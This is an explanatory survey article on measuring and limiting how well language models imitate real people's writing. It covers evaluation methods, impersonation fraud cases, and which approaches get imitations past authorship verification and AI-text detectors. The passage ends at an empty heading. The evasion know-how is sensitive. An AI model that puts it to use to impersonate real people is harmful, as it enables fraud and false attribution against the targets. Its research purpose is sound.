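# Measuring and limiting how well language models imitate specific real people

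## What it means for a model to imitate a real person

A language model imitates a real person when it produces text that reads as that person's own or answers questions as that person would. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue the text a user gives them. The target, the person being imitated, may be a novelist who died a century ago, a serving politician or somebody's sister. Researchers measure how close an imitation is by using authorship software, asking human judges, or comparing the model's answers with the target's own. Developers limit imitation by making models refuse some requests and by reducing the personal data that models learn from. The right of publicity, which exists mainly in US state law, also limits imitation by letting people control the commercial use of their identity.

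Forging other people's writing is much older than computers. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, trace it back through literary hoaxes to medieval political forgeries. Computer science took up the subject in 1950, when Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players, a woman and a man pretending to be her. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. Later versions of the game mostly tested whether a machine could pass as human, and models now do well at that. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, therefore proposed a harder version, in which the machine has to pass as a particular person to people who know them.

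### Style, knowledge and decisions

Style imitation means reproducing how a particular person writes, including their word choice, punctuation, and sentence length and structure. Persona imitation is a broader term that also covers what the person knows about their own life and what they would say, believe or decide.

A model can get some aspects of a person right and others wrong, as an invented example shows. Marta is a retired bus driver who texts in lower case, leaves out apostrophes and ends with a kiss. She spends every Saturday with her sister Jean in Hull, and she thinks kennels are cruel. A friend texts to ask if she can mind his dog on Saturday, and a model answers for her. If it writes "course i can love, drop him off sat morning x", the reply would convince a stranger but not the friend, who knows she spends Saturdays with Jean. If it writes "I am afraid I shall be at my sister's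 in Hull on Saturday, but I could take him on Sunday", the facts are right and the offer is like her, but nobody who has had a text from Marta would think she wrote it. The reply "cant sat, at jeans. stick him in kennels x" matches her spelling and her plans but contradicts her opinion of kennels.

Testers can try to separate style from personal knowledge by choosing what the conversation is about. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 conversation openers for people chatting with an imitation of someone they knew. Some openers tested style and needed little personal knowledge ("Do pineapples belong on pizza?"). Others, such as a request to describe a favourite vacation, needed facts about the target's life. The separation is rough, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. A clumsy style makes an answer less convincing even when its facts are correct, and people bring up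 shared memories whatever the topic. Answering the pizza question also means giving an opinion, and a close friend may well know the target's.

People change their style, including their humour and sarcasm, depending on who they are writing to, such as a boss or a brother. Knowledge is a further difficulty because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a good imitation must avoid expertise the target lacks. Human forgers seldom have this problem, but language models are trained on a great deal of law and medicine. An imitation of Marta fails if it explains the tax treatment of pensions in four clear paragraphs, because it shows more knowledge than she has.

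When Wellyanto and colleagues had people play their game without any machine, the interrogators relied on writing style, biographical facts such as age, and signs of personality such as curiosity or diligence. Personality fits more than one of the divisions above, because it shows both in how a person writes and in what they choose to do. Other researchers build a digital twin, a model that uses data about one real person to predict that person's answers or behaviour. They then compare its survey replies, or its choices in an economic game, with the person's own. These tests ignore style, so a twin could do well on them while writing nothing like the person.

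### Where the model gets its information

To imitate a real person, a model needs information about that person, which can come from its original training, the prompt, or further training on the person's texts.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. If the training text included the target's books, speeches or posts, or other people's writing about the target, the weights may store some of that text or specific facts from it, which is called memorization. If the model has memorized such material about a famous novelist, a user can ask for a paragraph in the novelist's style by giving only the name.

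A user can also put a few samples of the target's writing in the prompt (the text given to the model) and ask the model to write in the same way, which is called few-shot prompting. The model learns what it can from the samples for that exchange only, without any change to its weights. Gupta and Ishihara gave their models one sample per author (one-shot prompting), reasoning that a wrongdoer would favour a cheap method that needs little skill. Shi and colleagues used an excerpt of 15 to 38 messages from a real chat, which the person being imitated had picked as typical.

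A handful of messages can show that Marta leaves out her apostrophes, but they probably won't mention Jean. Putting her whole message history into every prompt would be unwieldy, and most of it would have nothing to do with the dog. Retrieval searches a store of the target's texts and adds only the relevant passages to the prompt, without changing the model itself. The simpler of the two retrieval systems that Shi and colleagues tried searched summaries of past conversations. It found the seven closest in meaning to the last four messages of the current chat and passed them to the model. During development, the researchers often found that such searches returned disjointed or outdated memories. Their second system therefore arranged the summaries in layers, with a broad heading such as a few years of quiz competitions above the particular tournaments, so that the program could start from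 the heading and work down.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights by training it further on a much smaller body of text, in this case one person's writing. Shi and colleagues paired each training example's context, a real conversation up to some point, with the reply the person sent next. After enough examples, the model tends towards replies like that person's without needing samples in the prompt. Their smallest training set had 500 examples, and the largest included nearly all of a person's message history.

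These methods are easy to combine, and there is some reason to do so. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier study, the Individual Turing Test, in which fine-tuning better captured the target's everyday chat style, while methods that looked things up did better on personal opinions and preferences. That study used one volunteer's messages, so it is only weak evidence about which method suits style and which suits opinions.

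Famous authors and private individuals differ mostly in which of these routes an imitator can use. Gupta and Ishihara note that many early studies of imitation used canonical writers, politicians and celebrities, whose large public record may make them easier for a model to learn than ordinary people. Marta's name alone doesn't help an imitator, so someone has to supply her texts. Other people fall in between, with a small public record under their own name, such as the product reviewers Gupta and Ishihara studied. Most of the reviewers in their source collection had five to seven reviews of about 700 words each, or roughly 3,500 to 5,000 words in all.

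Cost does little to protect a private person, since Shi and colleagues put the computing needed for their approach at under five dollars. Marta is protected because few people have her messages, and those who do are probably the people she wrote to. Every such archive also contains messages written by other people. Wellyanto and colleagues mention that when one commercial assistant gained access to users' message archives, the strongest public objection was on behalf of these correspondents, who had never agreed to it.

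### Who wants imitation, and whom it harms

The most ordinary use is a writing assistant that drafts email in its owner's voice. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine one that answers messages as its owner would, "with recipients none the wiser". They distinguish this from an assistant that adapts to its owner's preferences, which can suit the owner well without sounding like them. An email assistant needs to match its owner's style and have enough facts about them to avoid mistakes such as offering to meet on a Saturday when they are busy.

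Survey researchers want digital twins that answer a questionnaire as the real respondents would, and don't need them to match the respondents' writing style. The twins can be given a lot of data about each person. Wellyanto and colleagues cite one project that put two hours of interview transcript per person into the prompt, and another that used the raw text of a 500-question survey.

Memorial chatbots are meant to imitate a whole person. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* is about an early one, from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3. Joshua Barbeau used a website called Project December to talk with a simulation of his girlfriend, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier. Users of such a system want to recognise the person but know that the person is dead, so they are not deceived in the usual way.

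In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged scheme to steal about $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). According to the indictment, accounting staff received emails in the chief executive's name, followed by phone or video calls in which AI reproduced the executive's voice and sometimes face. A false lawyer then told the employee where to wire the money. The reported allegations mention AI in the calls but not in the emails, and one defendant allegedly had a handwritten script for playing the lawyer. Large impersonation frauds evidently do not need a model that writes like the victim's boss. Such a model would make the opening email more convincing, however, and Gupta and Ishihara describe the danger of fraudulent messages in the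 style of a manager or a relative.

Other people are harmed because someone attributes words to them that they never said. WFTV, a Florida television station, reported on Melissa Sims, who spent 24 hours in jail over messages that someone allegedly fabricated in her name with AI. Investigators later thought the evidence might be fake, but AI's role remains an allegation. A better documented case reached the Arizona Court of Appeals, and Brown (2026) summarizes the ruling in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*. At a sentencing for manslaughter, the victim's family showed a video that used AI to recreate the dead man's face and voice. In it, he appeared to express forgiveness, in words his sister had imagined. The judge treated the words as coming from the victim's heart. In September 2026 the appeals court vacated the sentence because the video presented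 the sister's statements as the victim's own, and it held that openly labelling the video as artificial did not fix the problem.

The French author Julien Blanc-Gras publicly complained of identity theft by AI over a book on sale at Amazon, according to H24info's *France : Quand l'intelligence artificielle usurpe la signature d'un écrivain* (2026). Besides the harm of a false signature, a model that writes in an author's style might take some of the author's readers, even if the text doesn't carry the author's name. One disputed book doesn't show how large or small that loss might be.

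### The Nicholl messages and the false Rubio

Jenny Nicholl, who was 19, disappeared in June 2005. Her family kept receiving text messages from her phone, The Independent reported, and police suspected that her former lover, David Hodgson, was sending them. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard compared the style of these messages with that of messages whose authors were not in dispute. He concluded that Nicholl was unlikely to have written them and that Hodgson was one of a small group of possible authors. Although this did not identify Hodgson as the writer, the linguistic evidence played an important role in the prosecution, according to Grant in *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers*. In February 2008, a court convicted Hodgson of her murder.

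The messages came from the victim's number, and the sender, a former lover, would have known a good deal about the victim's life. Gupta and Ishihara class the case among those in which the killer deliberately copied small features of the victim's style to mislead investigators. Expert comparison still exposed the forgery through differences in style.

A language model might do that part of the work better, but it is hard to find a recent case in which one certainly did. The best known possible case is from June 2025, when somebody posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used the messaging app Signal, left voicemails for at least two of them and sent a text message to another. A State Department cable dated July 3 (PBS, 2025) refers to "AI-generated text and voice messages", as quoted in KSL's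 *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*.

So there is an official statement that AI produced text as well as speech, but the claim that it copied Rubio's writing style comes from the press. A letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP quotes news coverage saying the tools imitated Rubio's "voice and writing style". eWeek's *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat* attributes the copied writing style to voice-generating software, which doesn't produce text, so the phrase may be loose reporting. Officials declined to disclose what the messages contained, so outsiders cannot compare them with Rubio's own. Accounts also conflict on whether the messages fooled anyone. eWeek reports that some recipients at first believed them, Fortune (2025) found no public evidence that anyone was fooled, and SC Media reports that officials considered the hoax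 unsuccessful and unsophisticated. The evidence that AI wrote text in Rubio's name is therefore good, but there is little evidence that it imitated his style skillfully.

Court filings make AI's role clearer in the case of James Florence, a Massachusetts man who was sentenced in July 2025 to nine years in prison for cyberstalking and possessing child sexual abuse material. He programmed at least three chatbots with the name, image and personal details of a woman he knew, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). The bots held sexually explicit conversations with strangers and told them how to find her. The prosecutors' account does not suggest that the bots imitated her writing style, which was unnecessary because the strangers had never met her.

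### Who has to be fooled, and with what data

Anyone testing an imitation must first decide whom it has to fool. Florence's bots had to convince strangers. The Nicholl messages had to convince a family, then the police, then a linguist who had other messages to compare them with. These are very different standards. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in the Individual Turing Test, methods that failed with the target's acquaintances did far better with strangers. The judge can also be a program that compares writing styles, which may accept a text that the person's sister would reject at once, or reject one she would accept. A survey twin is judged instead by how well its answers match the real person's.

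The tester must also decide what data the imitator has, which may be only a famous name, one public review, or a phone with years of messages on it. The test data should match what the imitator would really have, whether the imitation is feared or wanted. A test that gives the model ten years of private messages fairly measures what the target, a former partner, or a thief with the target's phone could do, but it is a poor guide to what a stranger could do with a single product review.

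## Measuring style imitation with authorship tests

Programs can score tens of thousands of imitations, far more than human readers could. Most of these programs come from the study of disputed authorship. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, September 2025) used them to test how well language models imitate ordinary people's writing, with 400 authors, four genres and more than 40,000 imitations per model. The six models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) are now far behind the best, but the procedure is still worth following, and the results show how a high score can mislead.

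### The procedure

The tester first chooses authors who have written enough text. Wang and colleagues used 50 journalists, 150 employees of the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers and 100 users of the forum site Reddit. For every group except the journalists, they kept texts of 100 to 1,500 words and picked the people who had written the most of them. They call these people everyday authors, but some were unusually prolific. The bloggers averaged about 250 texts each in the test set alone.

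Next, the tester splits each author's texts in half. One half supplies the samples for the prompts and also trains the scoring programs. The tester holds back the other half and will later compare each text in it with an imitation.

A separate model, GPT-4.1, then summarizes each held-out text. The summary provides the content of the text without showing the author's style. The imitating model receives this summary, the genre, an approximate length and five randomly chosen samples of the author's writing, with an instruction to write a new text in the same style. The imitation and the original should then differ only in style. The tester scores the imitation against either the original or the author's writing as a whole.

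Wang and colleagues also ran four of the models without any samples, using prompts that contained only the summary, genre and length, with no instruction to imitate anyone. These runs give a zero-sample baseline, which shows how well a text can score when the model generates it without information about the author's style. The tester can subtract this baseline from the scores obtained with samples to see what the samples added.

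### Authorship attribution

Authorship attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. Wang and colleagues trained two attribution programs for each genre on the candidates' real writing and averaged the two programs' results. They counted an imitation as a success if the target was among the five likeliest authors. On real texts held out from training, the programs ranked the true author in the top five 80% to 96% of the time, with emails lowest and blogs highest. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time with 50 journalists and about 3% of the time with 150 email writers.

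An attribution program of this kind always has to pick somebody from its list, so an imitation can succeed by being slightly more like the target than like the other candidates, even if it is not much like the target. Having a list also makes identification much easier. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, who had written 2,000 real but anonymous reviews of conference papers. The model named the right person for 55% of the reviews without a list, and for 76% when the prompt included the names of 3,672 reviewers.

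Attribution also depends on subject matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 92% on news with samples and 88% without them. Wang and colleagues explain that journalists cover distinct topics, so a program can identify a reporter from the topic of a story. Desai and colleagues tested how often a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, could identify authors from subject matter. For each of 34 new research papers, they asked the model to name two people who worked on the paper's problem. It named one of the paper's real authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% when given the title and abstract. When they gave it the full text and asked who wrote it, the figure was 76%.

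### Authorship verification

Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author, without needing a list of candidates. Wang and colleagues trained verification programs on pairs of real texts, 40% by the same author and 60% by different authors. The programs classified 88% to 91% of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers then paired each imitation with its original. The verification score is the percentage of these pairs that a program classified as having the same author.

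The percentage for real pairs counts both correct "same" and correct "different" answers, while the percentage for imitations counts only "same" answers. So a score of 95% for imitations doesn't mean that they resemble the author more closely than the author's own texts do. A program that answers "same" too readily will raise every imitation's score. A model can also raise its score by copying phrases from the samples, so Gupta and Ishihara want testers to also check for overlapping text.

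### Distance to a style profile

A style profile is a statistical description of how someone usually writes, based on features a program can count. Wang and colleagues took their features from two existing sets. LIWC covers linguistic and psychological cues in word choice, and WritePrints covers vocabulary and syntax. Each author's profile records the average of every feature, how much it varies from text to text, and which features rise and fall together.

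The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a new text would be for that author:

D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here x lists the feature values for the new text, and μ lists the author's average for each feature. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to a difference from μ if the author's own writing often differs in the same way.

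Suppose a blogger's sentences average 12 words, with a standard deviation of 3, and she uses an average of 4 commas per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 1. She tends to use commas more often when her sentences are longer, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Two imitations both average 15 words per sentence, but one has 5 commas per 100 words and the other has 3. Each is one standard deviation from her average on both features, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.1 from her average and the second about 3.2. The second is farther away because she rarely combines long sentences with few commas.

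In the September 2025 results, authors' real texts were closest to their profiles, and imitations made with samples were significantly closer than texts made without them. Wang and colleagues also counted how often a text was closer to its own author's profile than to other authors'. For real texts, this ranged from 69% for news to 82% for blogs.

The distance is smallest for a text that matches the author's average on every feature. Hardly any real text does that, so a bland composite could score better as an imitation than the author's own work. The profile also requires a lot of writing from each author. The Enron employees had about 26 training texts each, which is too few to estimate reliably how dozens of features vary together.

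### AI-text detection

The fourth score comes from a detector that classifies a text as written by a human or by AI. Wang and colleagues used GPTZero, a commercial detector, which classified at least 99% of the real texts as human. GPT-4o's imitations passed as human less than 1% of the time in news, forums and blogs, and 17% of the time in emails. Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations passed 54% of the time in emails and about 20% of the time in the other genres. The researchers warn that GPTZero may be particularly good at recognizing GPT models, in which case the gap is weak evidence of which model imitates better.

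An AI-text detector has no information about the target, so a text can pass even if it reads like someone else's writing. An imitation with all the target's habits can still fail because the model leaves traces in everything it writes. The detector's score is useful mainly when the people receiving the text are likely to run a detector.

Detectors have improved since then, but their published accuracy is usually measured on ordinary AI text. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1, a trained detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model released in November 2026, each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts while flagging almost no human ones. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on AI imitations of 99 bloggers, novelists and scientists, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. The detectors were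 nearly perfect on plain AI text but missed up to a fifth of the imitations, and did worst on scientific writing.

### What the verification scores show

The zero-sample baseline changes the meaning of the verification results. These are GPT-4o's scores from September 2025:

| Genre | With five samples | With no samples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95.3% | 93.1% | 2 |
| Emails | 96.2% | 85.0% | 11 |
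| Forums | 63.7% | 56.7% | 7 |
| Blogs | 19.4% | 8.2% | 11 |

On news, the verification programs nearly always labeled the pair "same author" even when GPT-4o had seen none of the journalist's writing, probably because both texts report the same events in the same kind of prose. Most of the 95% is therefore not evidence of imitation. A useful control would pair the original with another journalist's article about the same events. If the programs labeled that pair "same author" too, they would be responding to the shared story rather than the journalist's style.

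Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate people's styles in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The verification scores support this for emails, where samples added 11 points. GPT-4o's attribution score for emails also rose from 29% to 60%. The evidence for the claim about news is much weaker. The baseline there was already 93%, so even a perfect imitator could have gained only seven points, and the test could barely separate good imitations of journalists from poor ones.

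Blogs have the lowest score in the table but tie with emails for the largest gain. GPT-4o learned something from the bloggers' samples, although the programs still rejected four in five of its imitations. All six models scored between 17% and 21% on blogs and between 95% and 97% on news, so the genre mattered far more than the model.

The other scores differ on how bad the blog imitations were. In a follow-up on a smaller set of texts, Wang and colleagues averaged the results of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Only 19% of the blog imitations passed verification and 9% passed as human, but 44% succeeded at attribution. On style profile they scored 83%, compared with 82% for the bloggers' own writing in the main study. The same texts could therefore be reported as a success using only the style profile or as a failure using only verification.

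*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared three style measures from different research traditions and found that their results diverged. Only authorship verification, using a program called LUAR, passed the study's validation tests. That is a reason to give verification more weight than the other scores, provided that the program used has passed such tests and its scores are shown alongside a baseline.

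### More samples, or better chosen ones

Wang and colleagues tested whether five random samples were too few for the same three models to imitate someone well. They gave the models 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 samples, and none of the four scores changed much. Within that range, a low score is probably not due to a shortage of samples. The test doesn't show what effect hundreds of texts or fine-tuning would have.

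Choosing samples on the same topic as the text to be written made the results worse. For emails, verification fell from 95% to 81% and attribution from 69% to 36%. Verification also fell from 68% to 53% for forums and from 19% to 10% for blogs. The researchers suggest that samples on one topic show too little of the author's range. Retrieving the passages closest in meaning to the task may therefore supply the right facts but give a worse picture of the style.

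Choosing samples of about the same length as the original had mixed effects. Verification rose by two points at most, while the style-profile score fell in every genre. The share of emails that passed as human fell from 37% to 24%, but the share of forum posts that passed rose from 11% to 52%, even though their verification hardly changed. This suggests that a change can make text look more human without making it look more like the target's writing.

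The researchers also gave the model up to the first 50 words of the original text and asked it to continue. More of the continuations passed as human in all four genres, but authorship verification improved only for forums.

### Forensic systems and simple prompting

Zeng and Nini (March 2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested GPT-4o's imitations against six established verification methods of the sort a forensic linguist might use. The study covered emails by 76 Enron employees, text messages by 46 people and tweets by 60. For each genre, they took one text by a person who was not a target and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of each target. The content was therefore the same for every target and never came from the target's own writing.

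The researchers tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence of instruction to a procedure in which the model planned, wrote several drafts and voted for the best. They also used several verification methods. N-gram tracing, one of the simplest, measures how many short sequences of characters in the disputed text also occur in the author's known texts. LambdaG examines grammar by testing whether the pattern of function words, such as "of" and "the", is more probable for this author than for other people. For the three methods that don't use neural networks, the researchers hid most of the topic by replacing nouns, verbs and other content words with grammatical labels.

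Each method's score became a log-likelihood ratio, the form in which forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence:

LLR = log [ P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors) ]

A positive value is evidence that two texts have the same author, a negative value is evidence that they have different authors, and a value near zero supports neither conclusion. Nearly all the values for the imitations were negative. The evidence for different authors was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. Results from one neural method, AdHominem, mostly supported neither conclusion. The elaborate prompts did no better overall than the single-sentence prompt.

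Wang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4o on emails from the same company, and their programs accepted 96% of its imitations. Zeng and Nini point out that those programs were custom-built and had not been forensically validated. Content may explain as much of the difference between the results. In the earlier test, each imitation had the same content as an email the target had really written, and the programs accepted 85% of texts even when the model was given no writing samples. Content did not help the imitations in the later test.

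Zeng and Nini found that some methods rejected imitations more often than they rejected real texts by other people. For emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher on GPT-4o's imitations than on real emails by the target's colleagues. Since no rate can exceed 100%, LUAR can have rejected at most 59% of the colleagues' emails, which is a poor result for a verification program.

Zeng and Nini looked for an explanation in vocabulary. People reuse favourite words and stock phrases, and GPT-4o's texts were consistently more varied and less repetitive than the targets' own. They suggest that LUAR and STAR, another neural method, may partly be detecting AI. If so, a rejection doesn't prove that the model missed the target's style, because the method may have reacted to the model's own style, which is also present in the text. *PersonalBench* (August 2026), a test of personalized writing, reports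 a similar mix of styles. The model's own style dominated, but personalization left a clear trace when generated texts were compared only with each other, with an AUC of 0.918 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation).

Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025), in *Masks and Mimicry*, reported that stronger attacks using language models got imitations past an accurate verification model in up to 78% of attempts. This doesn't contradict Zeng and Nini, who simulated a beginner and say that a more sophisticated attacker might do better. The 78% is also a maximum against one verification model, whereas Zeng and Nini describe the general pattern across six. Established systems provide good evidence against someone who simply asks a chatbot for an imitation, but their record against a determined attacker is much less reassuring.

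### Tests of newer models

In *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime*, Thompson and Ishihara (2025) gave ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 one-shot samples from 50 Amazon reviewers to imitate. According to Zeng and Nini, the imitations reverted to the model's own exaggerated vocabulary. Thompson and Ishihara called for repeated testing as models improve, and Ishihara repeated this call in a 2026 study of ChatGPT based on forensic text comparison. Because models keep improving, Gupta and Ishihara describe their results, from models available in January 2026, as a snapshot.

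In late 2026, Desai and colleagues tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one posted in, but no writing samples, and asked it to write two comments in each user's style. Then they gave each comment back to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it, without providing a list of candidates.

The results depended on whether the model was already familiar with the account. For 74 of the 166 accounts (45%) that Opus 5.5 both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it named the target from at least one of the two imitations. It did so for only 9 of the 219 accounts that it rated as familiar but could not identify from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor could identify.

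Naming a username is much harder than placing the target among the five likeliest of 100 candidates, so 45% is an impressive result. The zero for unknown accounts also shows that the forum's name alone was not enough. But Opus 5.5 both wrote the imitations and judged them, so it could have imitated a mistaken idea of how somebody writes and then recognized that idea. This is less of a worry because it could identify these 166 users from their real comments, but a second model as judge would be a better check. There was also no summary to control what the imitations were about, so the model may have recognized a user's favourite subject as much as their style.

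Desai and colleagues contrast this result with the older models' poor results in Wang and colleagues' study. But Opus 5.5 relied on what it had learned about the users in training, while the older models relied on five samples from people who weren't named. To find out whether Opus 5.5 is better at imitating a stranger, researchers would have to give it the same five samples and summaries, and rerun the zero-sample baseline.

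## Checking whether a high score comes from imitation or copying

In their November 2026 study, Gupta and Ishihara tested how well six models imitated 100 Amazon reviewers. One model seemed to do far better than the rest, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison of its output with the writing samples in its prompt showed that it had copied extensively from the samples.

### The test

Gupta and Ishihara randomly divided six reviews by each reviewer into two groups of three. Each prompt contained one group, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a new review of 600 to 900 words. (They call this one-shot prompting, although each prompt contained three reviews.) The new review had to cover a product category that the samples did not, which made it harder for a model to score well on subject matter alone.

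The simple prompt told the model to learn the reviewer's style and write a review. The complex prompt also listed features to match, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and told the model not to copy specific sentences or phrases. With two groups of samples and two prompts, each model wrote four reviews per reviewer, or 400 in all.

### Style embeddings and cosine distance

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts by the same author get similar lists. Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR-MUD, a version of LUAR trained on Reddit posts, which turns each text into 512 numbers. Training adjusts the program to make the lists for two texts more similar if one person wrote both, and less similar if different people did. No single number stands for a habit such as using many commas, and a list has meaning only in comparison with other lists.

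Like an attribution program, an embedding program could learn to recognize topics instead of style. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) checked this by hiding the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training texts, which removed nearly half the words. In most cases the programs became only slightly worse at finding texts by the same author, so they can evidently rely largely on style. Some information about topic remains, which is why *StyleDistance* (2024) criticizes using LUAR as a style measure.

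Cosine distance measures how far apart two embeddings are:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a distance of 1. Lists that point in the same direction have a distance of 0.

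### Setting a same-author threshold

A distance of 0.30 is hard to interpret without comparable distances between human texts. To get these, Gupta and Ishihara paired two reviews from each of 2,144 reviewers and formed an equal number of pairs by different authors. They did this ten times. The average distance was 0.1967 for same-author pairs and 0.3713 for different-author pairs, and a threshold of 0.2648 separated the two groups best. An imitation passed if its distance from the samples was below that threshold.

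The separation is good but imperfect. A random same-author pair was closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time.

The threshold applies only to this embedding and this kind of text. Gupta and Ishihara tried six embedding programs, and the best threshold ranged from 0.12 to 0.40. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), which also used LUAR for authorship verification, set a new threshold for each collection of texts.

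### How the models scored

| Model | Mean distance, simple prompt | Mean distance, complex prompt | Passed, simple | Passed, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3052 | 0.2955 | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3845 | 0.3695 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.4484 | 0.4495 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.4661 | 0.4505 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.4874 | 0.4797 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.4470 | 0.5323 | 3% | 0% |

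Gemini 3 Pro's reviews averaged 0.3003 over both prompts, about 41% of the way from the different-author mean to the same-author mean. The threshold is 61% of the way. Of these reviews, 32.5% passed, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the other models.

The published overall mean for GPT 5.2 Pro is 0.4350, but its results on the two prompts average 0.4583. The per-prompt values are safer to use, and they place GPT 5.2 slightly ahead of GPT 5.2 Pro, the reverse of the published ranking.

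The bottom four models were farther from their targets than two random reviewers are from each other. Failing to pick up the target's style doesn't fully explain this, because a review in another person's style would be about 0.37 from the target on average. The models' own style probably added the remaining distance. Gupta and Ishihara also trained a classifier on simple word counts, and it could tell the six models and the human reviewers apart about 87% of the time. Its list of the most useful words includes several contractions twice, among them "I've" and "don't", probably because some texts had straight apostrophes and others curly ones. If so, the classifier relied partly on typography, which an impersonator could change with find-and-replace.

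### The overlap check

Gupta and Ishihara next compared each generated review with the three reviews in its prompt. Gemini 3 Pro copied 743 sentences exactly under the simple prompt and 690 under the complex prompt, which forbade copying. The ban may mostly have led to light rewording, since the number of sentences that were 70% to 84% the same rose from 1,013 to 1,168.

People repeat themselves too, so the researchers also compared each reviewer's first three reviews with the other three. They found 58 exact matches, with 300 reviews on each side of the comparison. Each model's total covers only 200 generated reviews, so rates are easier to compare than totals. The reviewers repeated about one sentence in every five reviews. Gemini 3 Pro copied three or four sentences in every review. DeepSeek 3.2, with 47 exact matches under the complex prompt, was about as repetitive as a human.

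Exact matching misses a sentence in which the model has changed a few words. For these cases the researchers used trigrams, which are runs of three consecutive words. The Jaccard score is the number of trigrams that two sentences share, divided by the number of different trigrams in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and the generated review had "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The first sentence has seven trigrams and the second has eight. They share five, from "to implement it" to "the hard part", so there are ten different trigrams in total and the score is 5/10 = 0.5.

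For each reviewer, the researchers took the highest score of any sentence pair, then averaged these maximums. The result was 0.33 for the reviewers' own writing, over 0.90 for Gemini 3 Pro and below 0.30 for every other model. Gemini 3 Pro's score means that it reused at least one sentence almost whole for nearly every reviewer, not that it copied 90% of its text.

A repeated stock phrase is weaker evidence of copying than a repeated joke. The reviewer who wrote "Happy with this purchase I would buy this again" might well have written it twice. Another reviewer had joked about thinking of a better brand only after buying a Proctor-Silex. The generated review repeated that joke, including a word in capitals, and changed only the product, to "the off-brand torture device".

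Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini 3 Pro's lead. Another of their results supports this, because the model's imitations were closer to the target when they shared more vocabulary with the samples (correlations of −0.37 and −0.41), while similarity in meaning made no clear difference. However, they did not score the imitations with the copied sentences removed, so it is unclear how many of the 32.5% would still have passed.

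Very low overlap is not a sign of good imitation either, because favourite phrases are part of a person's style. Most of the models repeated the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers themselves did. Claude Opus 4.5 is the best candidate for real imitation in this study, since it came second with little copying, but only 2.5% of its reviews passed.

### Why some authors were easier to imitate

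Consistent writers were easier to imitate. Gupta and Ishihara ranked the reviewers by how close their six reviews were to one another, then by how close the imitations came. The rankings had a correlation of 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and between 0.38 and 0.51 for four other models. For DeepSeek 3.2 it was 0.23, which was not statistically significant. How distinctive a reviewer was compared with the others made no reliable difference for any model.

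Part of this correlation may come from how the score works. If a reviewer's three samples lie far apart, no new text can be close to all of them, even one by the same reviewer. The researchers guarded against such built-in correlations when they tested the effect of topic by measuring similarity with separate programs, but they measured consistency with the same embedding that produced the scores. A fairer test would measure how much farther each imitation was from the samples than another real review by the same person. Whatever the cause, imitations of consistent writers will come closer to passing a verification system with one fixed threshold.

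### How far the results apply

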